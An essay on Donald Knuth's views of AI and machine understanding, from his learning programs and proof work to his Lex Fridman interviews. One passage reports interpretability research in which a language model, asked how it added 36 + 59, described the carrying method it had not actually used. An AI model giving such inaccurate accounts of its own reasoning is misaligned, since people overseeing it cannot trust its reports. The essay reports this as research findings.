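# Donald Knuth on AI and machine intelligence in his conversations with Lex Fridman

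## Learning programs, proof and beauty in Knuth's work before 2019

Donald Knuth, born in 1938, is an American computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, a multi-volume work on algorithms that he planned in 1962 and still has not finished. An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of exact steps that solves every instance of a problem. Knuth made the measurement of algorithms a subject of its own, and he wrote TeX, the typesetting program that mathematicians and physicists use for their papers. Artificial intelligence was never his field, but he has been around it since the 1950s and talked about it in two long interviews with the podcast host Lex Fridman.

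*Interview with Don Knuth* (Mansour, 2021) outlines Knuth's career. He earned his first degree at the Case Institute of Technology in 1960 and his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 1963. He joined Stanford University as a professor in 1968 and received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 1974. By then, three volumes of *The Art of Computer Programming* were out. He explained in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Who Can't Stop Telling Stories* that the books were new in their use of arithmetic to compare programs. He wanted to be able to say that one program was 13.8% better than another, rather than just better. He retired in 1993 to write the remaining volumes.

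Fridman recorded the first interview at Knuth's home, in the cramped office where Knuth does most of his work. He released it many months later, on 30 December 2019, as the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Donald Knuth*. It lasts about an hour and three-quarters. The second interview, an episode of the same name dated 9 September 2021, lasts more than two hours and twenty minutes.

AI takes up a modest share of both conversations. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's outline of the 2019 episode, the chapters on neural networks, artificial intelligence and the cognition of ant colonies total a little over nine minutes. A neural network is a learning system whose behaviour depends on many adjusted numbers rather than readable rules. In the podcast's outline of the 2021 episode, the chapters on the AI company OpenAI and on consciousness total about eighteen minutes. Machines that prove theorems hardly come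 up. Because the remarks are brief, a reader who wants to know what Knuth meant by words like "understanding" has to go back to his earlier work, which starts with a program that taught itself a children's game.

### A learning program in 1957

Machine learning means building a program's behaviour from data or experience rather than writing each rule by hand. Knuth first tried it at nineteen, when Case had just acquired an IBM 650, a computer that stored decimal digits on a spinning drum. He used it at night, when nobody else was around. His first program factored numbers and, by his account, had more bugs than lines. His second converted numbers from binary to decimal, and his third played tic-tac-toe. He had seen a machine built from telephone relays play the game at a Chicago museum and wondered whether he could write a program to play it.

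Knuth told Fridman in 2021 that the program contained three players, which he called Brains. Brain 1 put its mark in a random empty square. Brain 2 followed a built-in strategy known to be perfect. Brain 3 began with no knowledge and learned from results. Knuth could set any Brain against any other, or against a person at the console.

Brain 3 rated each position with a single digit from 0 (bad) to 9 (good), starting at 5 or 6. After a win, the program raised the digits for the winner's positions and lowered them for the loser's. A player with such a table can check every position it could move to and choose the one with the best digit.

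The table was hard to fit in the IBM 650's memory, which held 2,000 words of ten digits each. Those 20,000 digits had to hold the table, the program and the exchange with the user. Each of the nine squares can be empty or hold a nought or a cross, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the grid. At one digit for each, the table would have left only 317 digits for everything else, and each instruction took ten.

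Knuth got out of this by symmetry. Turning the board, or looking at it in a mirror, does not change how good a position is. Four rotations, each with or without a flip, produce eight versions of most positions, and one digit can serve all eight. An eighth of 19,683 is about 2,460. The true count is a little higher because a symmetrical position has fewer than eight distinct versions, and the empty board has only one. To get it exactly, take each of the eight symmetries, count the fillings that it leaves unchanged, and average. Doing nothing preserves all 19,683. A quarter turn in either direction preserves 27, since all four corners must match and so must all four edge squares. A half turn preserves 243, and each of the four reflections preserves 729:

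(19,683 + 2 × 27 + 243 + 4 × 729) / 8 = 2,862

A table of 2,862 digits fits into 287 words and leaves more than 1,700 for everything else.

Knuth then had two untrained players learn by playing each other. After about 600 games they settled into a safe draw every time. Knuth was speaking from memory sixty-four years later and said he had forgotten the exact number. A novice version of Brain 3 also learned to play well against a skilled opponent, but it learned only to avoid mistakes, not to play for a win. Knuth attributed this to his own design and said a different reward could have favoured brilliant play.

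The digits changed after wins and losses, so positions that led to defeat received lower values and the players stopped entering them. Perfect play by both sides in noughts and crosses ends in a draw, and once every game was a draw, the table stopped changing. The scheme gave no extra credit for setting a trap that might catch a careless opponent. The program's author could trace its eventual behavior to a specific choice about scoring.

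Knuth could also have read the program's ratings directly. Each digit belonged to one position (or one family of mirror images), so anyone with a printout could look up the program's rating of any position. The numbers in a neural network have no such labels, which was Knuth's complaint in 2019 when he called neural networks hard to trust.

Knuth did not see any of this as a step towards thinking machines. When Fridman asked about the discussions of what computation is that the British mathematician Alan Turing's work had inspired in those years, Knuth answered that they were "way too philosophical" for a freshman. He enjoyed controlling the machine, and he told Fridman that after finishing the program he felt he understood programming.

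### Equations as rewriting rules

In 1970 Knuth and Peter Bendix published a procedure that let a computer do a certain kind of algebra by itself. It addresses the word problem, which is to decide whether two expressions in an algebraic system must be equal, given a few equations that hold in that system. No algorithm solves this problem in general, but the Knuth-Bendix procedure solves it in many interesting cases.

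The program first turns each equation into a one-way rule that replaces the larger side with the smaller, according to a fixed ordering. Every replacement makes an expression smaller, so the rewriting eventually stops. To compare two expressions, the program rewrites both as far as possible and checks whether the results are identical. This test is reliable only if the order of the replacements doesn't affect the result, and with the original equations it usually does. The program therefore searches for expressions that two rules can rewrite differently. Whenever the results differ, it adds a new rule to reconcile them and searches again.

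In one example of such a step, the program starts with three laws of a group, a system with one operation: (a·b)·c = a·(b·c), a·e = a, and a·a⁻ = e, where e is the neutral element and a⁻ is the inverse of a. The second law turns (a·e)·b into a·b, while the first turns it into a·(e·b). Neither result can be simplified further, so the program adds the rule that a·(e·b) becomes a·b. By continuing like this, it derives two new laws, e·a = a and a⁻·a = e.

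According to MathWorld's *Knuth-Bendix Completion Algorithm*, the procedure can end with a complete set of rules, end in failure, or run forever. Even an equation as simple as a·b = b·a causes difficulty, because neither side is smaller than the other. *Knuth-Bendix Algorithm*, a page at the University of Texas, adds that some rather simple systems have no solution of this kind. When the procedure succeeds, a machine can settle questions that used to require ingenuity, and a patient person can check every step by hand.

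### Art and science in the 1974 lecture

Knuth (1974) defended the title of his books in *Computer Programming as an Art*, the Turing Award lecture he gave in San Diego on 11 November of that year. Computer scientists had been calling since 1959 for programming to stop being an art and become a disciplined science, as though art were something shameful. Knuth researched the word and found two senses. In the older sense, an art is a skill that people have devised, as opposed to something that comes from nature or instinct. Science was knowledge and art was its application, so astronomy was the science behind the art of navigation. The newer sense is that of the fine arts, which aim at beauty.

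Knuth proposed a modern test for the old distinction between science and art. We have a science of something when we understand it well enough to "teach it to a computer", and anything we do without that understanding is still an art. Turning an art into a science therefore means learning how to automate it. His best explanation for using a computer as the test came in 2020, when he told Quanta Magazine that a person may nod politely without following an explanation, whereas a computer does exactly what the programmer told it.

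The test works when a person writes the procedure down, but less well when the computer learns it from experience. Knuth understood the rule by which Brain 3 changed its digits, but he never had to teach it any good moves. The difference hardly matters in noughts and crosses, because he already knew the perfect strategy and had given it to Brain 2. In a harder task, a machine could acquire a skill that nobody can explain. The activity would then be automatic but, by Knuth's standard, still not a science. He did not discuss that case in 1974.

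Knuth said AI had made significant progress, but he saw "a huge gap" between what computers would do in the foreseeable future and what ordinary people can do. He said the insights people have when they speak, listen, create or write programs were still beyond science. He also did not think anyone would ever completely reach the goal of "automatic programming", which is to build machines that write better programs than people do, given only a statement of the problem. He still called the research extremely important, because everything we learn about programming makes us better at it ourselves.

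Knuth was saying much the same a little over six years later, when the AI researcher Nils Nilsson wrote to a number of leading scientists in January 1981 to ask what they thought of AI. Knuth replied that AI had by then done essentially everything that requires "thinking", but had failed at most of what people and animals do "without thinking". The first claim was generous, since the best human chess players still beat every program at the time. He added that the knowledge people gained while building AI programs mattered more than the use of the programs.

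Knuth said he felt most deeply about the second half of the lecture, which was on beauty. He told his audience that the chief goal of his work was to help people write beautiful programs. He remembered the thrill of reading one in 1958, the listing of Stan Poley's assembler SOAP II, and said the possibility of writing such programs had hooked him on programming. He was proudest of a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions) that he had fit into 4,096 words of memory.

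Knuth did not give a single definition of a beautiful program. In his 1974 lecture he listed several ways for a program to be good, such as working correctly, being easy to change, being readable, interacting gracefully with its users and using the machine efficiently. When Fridman asked him in 2021 what makes a program beautiful, he said there were dozens of answers and that his own changed from hour to hour. He said that at one level a program is beautiful if it works at all, but it can also be beautiful because it is easy to understand or makes you laugh. Knuth knew that elegance and readability can conflict. In the 1974 lecture he warned that "premature optimization is the root of all evil", though he immediately softened "all" to "most". Programmers who tried to make everything fast had produced needlessly complicated code that was hard to repair and ultimately no faster.

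Knuth ended by asking tool designers not to make systems so automatic that all the action goes on behind the scenes. His example was the optimizing compiler, which mysteriously speeds up a program and "never explains what it does". Programmers were guessing wrongly about where their programs spent time, and such a compiler did not show them. He preferred tools that reported how much time each line took and let the programmer decide. He said that some tasks suit machines, others need human insight, and a good system balances the two.

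### Programs for people to read

Knuth's answer to programs that nobody can follow was literate programming, a way of writing a program as an explanation for people, with the code included. His 1984 paper *Literate Programming* asks programmers to concentrate on telling people what they want the computer to do, instead of seeing their main task as instructing the computer. He compares the programmer to an essayist, who chooses names carefully and introduces ideas in the order that best suits a reader.

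In the paper, Knuth demonstrates this with a program that prints the first thousand prime numbers. The first section states the whole program as a single English phrase. Later sections expand the phrase into two tasks, filling a table with primes and printing the table, and then expand each task, with a paragraph of reasons before every few lines of code. Knuth deals with the printing first and does not need to say what a prime number is until section 13. All of this is in one file, which a program called WEAVE turns into a readable document and another called TANGLE turns into code for the machine. Because both come from the same file, the explanation and the code stay consistent.

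When Fridman asked on his podcast in 2019 how this fitted with Knuth's love of formal mathematics, Knuth replied that we understand a complicated thing better when we see it from at least two sides. He said a good technical writer says everything twice, formally and informally, and tries not to be obvious about it. His example was a puzzle on his desk made of boxes with arrows, in which the solver must write in each box how many different numbers appear in the boxes it points to. A correspondent had sent him a solution as a string of logical statements about abstract variables. To follow it, Knuth turned the statements into speech, with a box saying that it contained a three and was pointing at a one, a two and a six.

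In literate programming, the prose has to explain why a program's steps are there, which the 1974 test leaves out. A computer will expose a missing step, but it will run a program perfectly well when nobody remembers the reasons for its steps. Knuth found that writing this way also made his code better, and he does it even for throwaway programs because he gets them right faster. In 2021 he said that the reader he most often had in mind was himself, a week or a year later, and he brought the same concern for understanding to his answer about AI-written code.

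Knuth admitted in the 1984 paper that programming is a personal activity and that the method that suited him might not suit everybody. In 2019 he conceded that some people find writing hard, and said he was the wrong person to judge.

### Computers that prove identities

The first volume of *The Art of Computer Programming* (1968) includes an exercise to develop computer programs for simplifying sums with binomial coefficients. Knuth gave it a difficulty rating of 50, the highest on his scale and reserved for research problems. *A=B* (Petkovšek, Wilf and Zeilberger, 1997) prints the exercise at the front of the book and goes on to solve it.

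In *Don Knuth's Foreword to A=B*, dated 20 May 1995, Knuth sharpened his old definition by writing that science is what we can explain to a computer and "Art is everything else we do". An important part of mathematics had just moved from art to science, because a mechanical procedure could now solve sums that used to require brilliant insight. The new methods solved sums he had wrestled with for years, and he was delighted, comparing himself to a child with a new toy.

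One of his examples is small enough to check by hand. Write C(m, r) for the number of ways to choose r things out of m. The claim is that if you add up C(2n−2k, n−k) × C(2k, k) for every k from 0 to n, the total is always 4ⁿ. For n = 2 there are three terms:

- k = 0: C(4, 2) × C(0, 0) = 6 × 1 = 6
- k = 1: C(2, 1) × C(2, 1) = 2 × 2 = 4
- k = 2: C(0, 0) × C(4, 2) = 1 × 6 = 6

They add up to 16, which is 4². No number of checks like this proves the claim for every n. Knuth had once found a tricky proof, and wrote that he could have had a proof immediately with the methods in the book.

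Comparing two neighbouring cases shows roughly how such a proof works. The terms for n = 1 are 2 and 2. Subtracting four times these from the terms for n = 2, which are 6, 4 and 6, leaves −2, −4 and 6, with running totals of −2, −6 and 0. The computer looks for a single formula that gives these running totals for every n. Because they always end at zero, each sum must be four times the one before. The first sum, for n = 0, is 1, so the sum for any n is 4^n. Finding the formula may require a computer, but school algebra is enough to check it.

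The second example in the foreword was one Knuth had met the day before. He squared both factors in each term and got sums beginning 1, 8, 88, 1088, but could see no pattern in them. Within a few minutes the algorithm gave him a rule for calculating each sum from the two before it. That rule made it possible to show that no simple formula exists. He pointed out that the computer had answered a question about which he had no decent guess.

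Knuth found neural networks hard to trust, but he had no objection to machines taking over mathematical work, even work he was proud of doing himself. These machines followed procedures that their inventors could explain and gave results that he could check. He did not expect mathematicians to run out of things to do, because people "always leap into new territory" once they understand the old. Petkovšek and colleagues also had reassurance from Daniel Richardson, who proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide every identity built from rational numbers, π, the logarithm of 2, a variable and a handful of ordinary functions such as the sine. A universal proof machine is therefore impossible even for statements of the form A = B, and their book offers machines for particular families of them.

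## The 2019 conversation: real understanding and the appearance of it

About twenty-five minutes into the first interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman described machine learning as a way to construct algorithms from data. He asked what Knuth thought of a branch of computer science where the data almost matter more than the mechanism. Knuth replied briefly that the method seemed to suit "a certain kind of non-geek", which was probably why it had taken off. But he said it was hard to trust because even the people who work with it "have no idea what has been learned".

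Knuth uses "geek" to mean someone whose mind happens to suit computers. He counts himself as one and means no insult by "non-geek". In *Twenty Questions for Donald Knuth*, a 2014 InformIT interview, he put geeks at about 2% of the population. He had checked the figure against enrolments at the University of Illinois, where 220 of the 11,000 graduate students in 1977 were studying computer science.

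Knuth told Fridman that geeks don't mind a procedure with ten steps that all do something different, and that they move between levels of detail without noticing. A geek hunting for a bug will wonder in quick succession about a mistyped card, a wrong instruction and a wrong value in the machine. In a neural network, the highest level is its behaviour and the lowest is a mass of numbers, and in 2019 a programmer could read very little in between. Knuth didn't connect this to neural networks himself, but it would explain why they appealed to him so little.

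### The illusion of understanding

Fridman asked Knuth for his view of the AI community since the 1960s. Knuth said that people trying to mimic intelligence had pushed computer science forward, maybe more than any other group, and that AI had been "a great source of good problems" throughout. Earlier in the conversation he had said that many methods in his favourite subject, searching through huge numbers of possible arrangements, first appeared in AI or cryptography.

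Fridman then asked whether the possibility of algorithms with echoes of intelligence captivated Knuth. Knuth said it captivated him less than it did most people in the field, but that this didn't make them wrong. He worried about people starting to believe that they had succeeded. He saw "a huge gap", the same words he had used in his 1974 lecture, between really understanding something and giving the illusion of understanding it.

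Asked whether one could create without understanding, Knuth answered, "I do that all the time too," and said this was why he uses random numbers. He would not call machine intelligence impossible, but he saw nothing "coming any closer" to what he would consider intelligence. At the time, the best-known language model (a neural network trained on text to write prose, code or mathematics) was OpenAI's GPT-2, which wrote fluent paragraphs that soon became incoherent. *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in 2026 Knuth greeted a mathematical result from a later model with "Shock! Shock!"

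Knuth's remark about random numbers makes more sense beside a story he told later in the interview. He had wanted to learn about the Bible, a subject too large to finish, so he took a random sample of about sixty verses and read what the best scholars had written on each. Choosing the verses required no judgment about which ones mattered, but Knuth understood why sampling works. Engineers who train a neural network are in a similar position, since they know how the training procedure adjusts the numbers and why that tends to reduce errors. The comparison therefore supports them more than Knuth acknowledged. Unlike a random sample, however, a trained network contains a hidden skill that needs explaining.

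Knuth gave Fridman no way of telling real understanding from the illusion of it. Turing had taken up the problem in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Some critics objected that a machine might produce the right words without thinking. Turing replied that we can judge other people only by their behaviour too, and that we politely assume they think. He imagined an examiner asking a machine whether "a spring day" or "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet it had written. Teachers already use oral examinations to find out whether a student has understood something or learned it like a parrot. If a machine kept answering such questions sensibly, Turing thought, few people would dismiss it as a parrot.

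Knuth's distinction matters in practice, because a student who has memorized a proof gets stuck when the examiner changes one of the conditions, while a student who understands it can usually adapt. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block found a gap in Turing's test, which judges a machine only by its behaviour. A machine with a stored table of sensible replies for every possible conversation of up to an hour would pass by looking up each answer, but hardly anyone would say it understood the conversation. Block's example supports Knuth, because it makes the way a machine reaches its answers matter as well as the answers. But nobody could build the machine, since the table would need more entries than the universe has atoms. A real machine that copes with enough unfamiliar questions must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up the answers.

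Knuth's 1974 test, whether we can teach a task to a computer, doesn't show whether the machine understands the task, because it measures the teacher's understanding. It doesn't measure even that for trained networks, which can recognize faces although nobody knew how to write down rules for doing so.

### Reading a network from the inside

Knuth's "no idea" had become too strong by 2025, when Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an interpretability study of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at its output. A single unit in such a network is hard to interpret because it usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a more readable substitute that reproduces the network's activity with "features", many of which correspond to something recognizable, such as a place or a rhyme.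 They then traced how features affect one another and checked the result by changing some features in the original model.

In one test, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace went from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model's answer changed to Sacramento. The model had been combining two facts, because replacing the state would not have changed the answer this way if it had memorized "Austin" as the answer for Dallas.

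Another test was the sum 36 + 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer, while a second used the 6 and the 9 to compute its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Knuth's worry fits this case well because the model fluently explained a method it had not used, though the method it did use was reasonable.

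People can't reliably explain their own thinking either, and Knuth has said this of himself. He told InformIT that he and his colleagues are completely sure of the formulas he writes down for a program's average running time, yet he has no formal tools to prove them right. "I don't really understand my reasoning processes at all!" he said, adding that he loses no sleep over it. He trusts this reasoning because of long experience and other people's agreement, even though he can't explain it. Users of a neural network can likewise point to its record, though a good record is weaker evidence of how it will perform in unfamiliar situations.

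Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those it captured only part of what the model did. Knuth's complaint therefore still holds in a weaker form, because researchers can check some of what a model has learned but cannot go through it line by line as he went through Poley's assembler.

### Ants and the Game of Life

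Fridman next asked how Knuth's way of sorting a list would differ from an ant colony's. Knuth had said in 2014 that understanding how ant colonies manage organized work might be the key to understanding human cognition, but he objected that sorting isn't cognition. He explained that he liked ants because "at least we can see what they're doing". An observer can record which ant has met which, and ants communicate by scent, touch and sight. In a brain, it is much harder to tell to what extent the neurons are passing signals.

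Knuth suggested thinking of an ant colony as one being, much as he considers himself one person although he is made up of cells and microbes. If one ant is crushed, he said, the colony might feel something like a sting. He added that if colonies do have the secret of cognition, we have a better chance of finding it there because we can measure the signals.

Knuth presented this as a possibility and offered no evidence that a colony thinks. He had admitted in 2014 that the ants invading his house kept baffling him. The idea also fits badly with his distrust of neural networks. An engineer can record every signal in a network exactly, run it again and change one number to see what happens, which people who study ants can't do with a colony. Neural networks would therefore be among the best-understood things in the world if seeing the signals were enough to understand a system.

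Knuth came close to conceding this when Fridman mentioned the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell dies or stays dead. These rules are enough to simulate any computer. Knuth agreed that we understand exactly what the basic parts are, "but still, it doesn't say that I understand life". The game had given him a better idea of what a deterministic universe would mean, and what free choice might mean in one.

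### Algorithms that nobody can write down

Knuth also believes that far more algorithms exist than anybody could ever understand or use. Fridman had asked about this before they reached AI, and Knuth contrasted his view with what he described as the popular idea that if an algorithm exists, somebody will find it. He gave two examples that rest on existence proofs, which establish that something exists without necessarily showing how to find it.

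One example was Hex, a game on a board of hexagonal cells. Two players take turns placing stones. White tries to connect the left and right edges, and Black the top and bottom. A full board always contains exactly one such connection, so the game can't end in a draw. Because the game is also finite, one player must have a strategy that always wins.

Knuth gave a garbled version of the next step, with the second player mimicking the first. The correct argument, which he credits to the mathematician John Nash, has the first player do the stealing:

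1. Suppose the second player has a winning strategy.
2. The first player puts a stone anywhere, then ignores it and plays as if second, using that strategy with the colours and directions swapped.
3. If the strategy ever calls for the cell where the ignored stone already lies, the first player puts a new stone anywhere else and ignores that one instead.
4. An extra stone of your own can never hurt you in Hex, so the first player wins.
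5. Both players cannot win, so the second player never had a winning strategy, and the first player must have one.

Nothing in the proof shows what the winning moves are. A computer could find them by trying every possible game, but a 100-by-100 board allows about 10⁴⁷⁷¹ arrangements of white stones, black stones and empty cells. Knuth told InformIT he couldn't believe anyone would ever know the strategy for a board that size.

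In Hex, anyone can write down the exhaustive search, and the only problem is that it takes too long. Knuth's other example goes further. It comes from a theorem by Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour about graphs, which are sets of points, some joined by lines. You get a minor of a graph by deleting points or lines, or by shrinking a line until its two ends merge. A graph is planar if you can draw it on paper without lines crossing. Deleting and shrinking never make lines cross, so every minor of a planar graph is also planar.

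Robertson and Seymour proved that any class of graphs with this property has a finite list of forbidden minors, the smallest graphs outside the class. A graph belongs to the class exactly when it contains none of them. The two forbidden minors for planar graphs are five points all joined to one another and three houses each joined to the same three utilities.

A short calculation shows that neither graph is planar. If a connected planar drawing has V points, E lines and F regions (counting the outside), then V − E + F = 2. Every region has at least three sides, and every line counts as a side twice, so 3F ≤ 2E, which gives E ≤ 3V − 6. With five points, that allows at most nine lines, but the first graph has ten. The second graph joins houses only to utilities, so it has no triangles. Every region therefore has at least four sides, which gives E ≤ 2V − 4. With six points, that allows at most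 eight lines, but the graph has nine.

A computer can check whether a graph contains a given forbidden minor in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the graph's size. Because the list of forbidden minors is finite, checking each one gives a polynomial-time test for every such class. But the theorem doesn't supply the list, and someone who has found twenty forbidden minors may have no way of knowing whether there are more.

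Michael Fellows and Michael Langston pointed out in 1988 that the theorem guarantees a polynomial-time test for whether a given graph can be made out of string in three dimensions so that no closed loop forms a knot. At the time, nobody knew any test for this, however slow.

### Why Knuth thinks P equals NP

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route through a network that visits every point exactly once, is in NP because a computer can quickly follow a proposed route and check whether it works. Whether P and NP are the same is the most famous open question in computer science, and most computer scientists think they differ (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

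Knuth thinks P and NP are the same. He told InformIT that Robertson and Seymour's result was the deciding factor for him. By his definition, P = NP means that, for some number M, an algorithm exists that solves every NP problem of size n within nᴹ steps. He sees no reason for M to be small, and suggested imagining a number like 10↑↑↑↑3. In this notation, 10↑3 is 1,000, 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and each further arrow repeats the previous operation. With an M that large, he argued, so many algorithms run within nᴹ steps that it is hard to believe they all fail.

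None of this would have practical use, and Knuth expects any proof to be an existence proof that leaves M unknown. Automathon's *Knuth on P v NP, god(s)* quotes him from a 2018 profile as saying, "It's probably true that P equals NP, but we will never know why".

Knuth told Fridman that his intuition about P versus NP was by no means a proof. Some people argue that P cannot equal NP because so many brilliant people have failed to find the algorithm. Knuth answered that just as many have failed to prove that there isn't one. Fridman compared that argument to saying that aliens don't exist because we haven't found them. Knuth joked that they may have existed, but "discovered machine learning or something and then blew each other up", which was the closest he came in the 2019 conversation to discussing AI as a danger.

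The number of possible algorithms is weak evidence, though. There are just as many for deciding who wins from a given chess position on an n by n board, yet Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. A proof can rule out infinitely many candidates at once, as the calculation above does for all the ways you could try to draw the five-point graph.

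His claim that nobody would know the algorithm also needs qualifying. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that runs all possible programs side by side, gives the shorter ones more time and checks whatever they produce. If P = NP, this method already finds solutions in polynomial time wherever they exist, so we may have the algorithm without knowing that it is fast. It would still be useless, because the program that succeeds might get only a tiny share of the running time, and this supports Knuth's practical point.

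The recent evidence is mostly against Knuth. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any algorithm for certain NP problems must be. Knuth's argument would lead one to expect surprises of that sort. Aaronson raised his confidence by a point in November 2026, after both companies published AI proofs that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. According to Basu and Sabin, he wrote a day later that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

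### Decision diagrams and programs that work anyway

Knuth is impatient with theoretical limits in his own work. When Fridman asked which ideas had changed how he saw a whole class of problems, Knuth named binary decision diagrams, which Randy Bryant introduced in 1986. They represent Boolean functions, which take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. Knuth had been programming since the 1950s and had thought everything about such basic logic was already known.

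A decision diagram tests one input at a time, in a fixed order, and branches on the result. Merging identical parts makes the diagram smaller. Suppose you want to know whether an odd number of 100 inputs are "yes". A full table would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. In the diagram, all that matters at each step is whether the count so far is odd or even, so it contains one test for the first input and two for each of the other 99, for a total of 199.

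Theorists soon began to describe what decision diagrams couldn't do. Bryant himself proved that for the middle digit of a product of two binary numbers, the diagram grows exponentially whatever order you choose for the variables. Knuth said this gave the diagrams a bad name, though for years they were the standard way to design computers. He was sure that theorists would show within ten years "why machine learning doesn't solve everything". He didn't mean this as a criticism of machine learning. He told Fridman that he takes huge delight in solving a problem he couldn't solve before, even when he still can't solve a larger version.

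He has the same attitude to SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. With 100 variables there are again 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, yet solvers work so well that one exercise in his book asks the reader to find a 100-variable problem that is hard for them. Knuth wrote fifteen solvers while preparing the chapter. He told InformIT in 2014 that "almost nothing is known" about why their methods work as well as they do, and that people had introduced most of the important methods for the wrong reasons.

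Knuth was happy to use programs whose success nobody could explain. A solver's answer, unlike a neural network's opinion or diagnosis, is simple to check by putting the values into the conditions and seeing whether they hold. When there is no solution, the solver can produce a proof for another program to check, though a person may be unable to follow it. Knuth once spent a couple of days trying to see how a computer had come up with a 5,000-step proof about colouring a small graph, and gave up. He thought new tools might one day pick out the "aha moments" in such proofs.

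In 2014, a questioner asked Knuth what theorem proving would look like in a hundred years. Knuth called himself a notoriously bad prophet, then guessed that computers would help discover 38.1966% of theorems and that 0.7297% would have computer-checked proofs that "cannot be understood by mortals". The decimals are a joke, since one number comes from the golden ratio and the other from a constant in physics.

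Such proofs arrived in large numbers twelve years later, in October 2026, when OpenAI released AI work on 372 problems. Some of it had been checked in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. One of them settled a conjecture that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for as long as he had known her. She told him the paper was impossible to read without help from an AI.

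## The 2021 conversation: AI-written code, loss of control and consciousness

When Knuth returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast in September 2021, programmers had just begun to try GitHub Copilot, which GitHub built on Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained on code. Fridman explained that you type the first line of a function and a comment about what it should do, and Copilot writes the rest. He heard "echoes of literate programming" in this. He said the code was often very good, though not provably right.

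Knuth asked how you know whether it did a good job. Fridman answered that you could see a lot of examples where it had.

Correct answers on a few examples are weak evidence that a program works, as Knuth's own first program shows. In 1957, probably on his first night with it, the program correctly factored 30 into 2, 3 and 5. But it punched its answer on a single 80-column card, using ten columns per factor, so it had room for only eight factors. It could not fit the answer for 512, which is nine twos multiplied together, and testing it on numbers like 30 would never have exposed the fault.

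### Accepting what seems to work

Knuth then said that we would be "losing more and more control" over machines every year. People hand a task to a machine because the result seems to work. When two sides with competing interests disagree about a machine's decision, neither understands why the machine made it. He said people can already see that this is bad, but it will be worse in five or ten years because each system builds on something from the year before.

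He gave no example, but a bank refusing a loan on a program's advice would be one. Neither the applicant nor the bank would know the reason, so they couldn't dispute or defend it. If next year's program is trained on this year's decisions, the unexplained refusal becomes evidence for later refusals.

Small risks also compound across layers, so a part that nearly always works may be fine by itself but too unreliable to build on. If a system depends on 100 parts, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

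The attitude reminded Knuth of a colleague at Caltech in the 1960s, whose lectures were so inspiring that it took an hour to start wondering what he had actually said. The colleague thought it didn't matter whether a computer got the right answer, only whether it made you happy. He reasoned that if your boss paid for it, you had a job and could take care of your wife. "We're going that way," Knuth said. When Fridman concluded that Knuth was on the side of correctness rather than beauty or happiness, Knuth corrected him, saying he was "on the side of understanding."

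Understanding a program is a stricter requirement than correctness. A correct answer is enough for someone who needs it once, but anyone who has to change the program later, or justify its decision to a person it harmed, needs to know why the answer is correct.

Knuth came back to the subject about forty minutes later, when Fridman asked about the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman had found that physics students in Brazil were learning to pass exams without learning any physics. He offered to turn to any page of their textbook and say what was wrong with it, even though his host had written it. Knuth said this was very much like what they had been discussing, and described a cartoon that his colleague Robert Floyd loved in the 1960s. In it, two men stand in front of a big computer. One boasts that it can do in a second what would take a million people a hundred years, and the other asks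 how he knows it's right.

Some answers are easy to check, even if they took a long time to find. Anyone can verify a number's factors by multiplying them together. Knuth hid a joke in the second volume of *The Art of Computer Programming* behind a cipher that nobody could break in 2021. He thought breaking it might take a hundred years, but whoever succeeds will know at once, because the message will be readable. A medical diagnosis has no such built-in check, and neither does a program that must work on every possible input.

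### Medicine, weapons and human judgment

Knuth said AI systems would be "really marvelous" if they gave better diagnoses, guided scientific experiments or helped cure diseases. He became worried when they affected people's lives "in a serious way", and his example was code for a "slaughter bot".

Whether anyone can check the output before it does harm explains the difference between his examples better than seriousness alone, since a wrong diagnosis can kill too. A doctor can order another test and a scientist can run the experiment, but an autonomous weapon may fire before anyone has looked at its reasons.

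Knuth repeated his 2019 joke that such inventions might explain why we hear nothing from extraterrestrials, this time suggesting that they want nothing to do with us. When Fridman asked whether he worried about existential threats from AI, Knuth said that people could now do far more harm than they could a hundred years ago.

Knuth said he could be optimistic only by looking around the room. Somebody had invented each of the pencils, books, tables and microphones, and we inherit millions of such things. He found it inconceivable that all of them would be free of problems, so he was amazed at how much works. Part of the explanation must be that people keep repairing what fails, and that a broken pencil does not bring down the table, whereas a fault in one layer of software can break the layers built on it.

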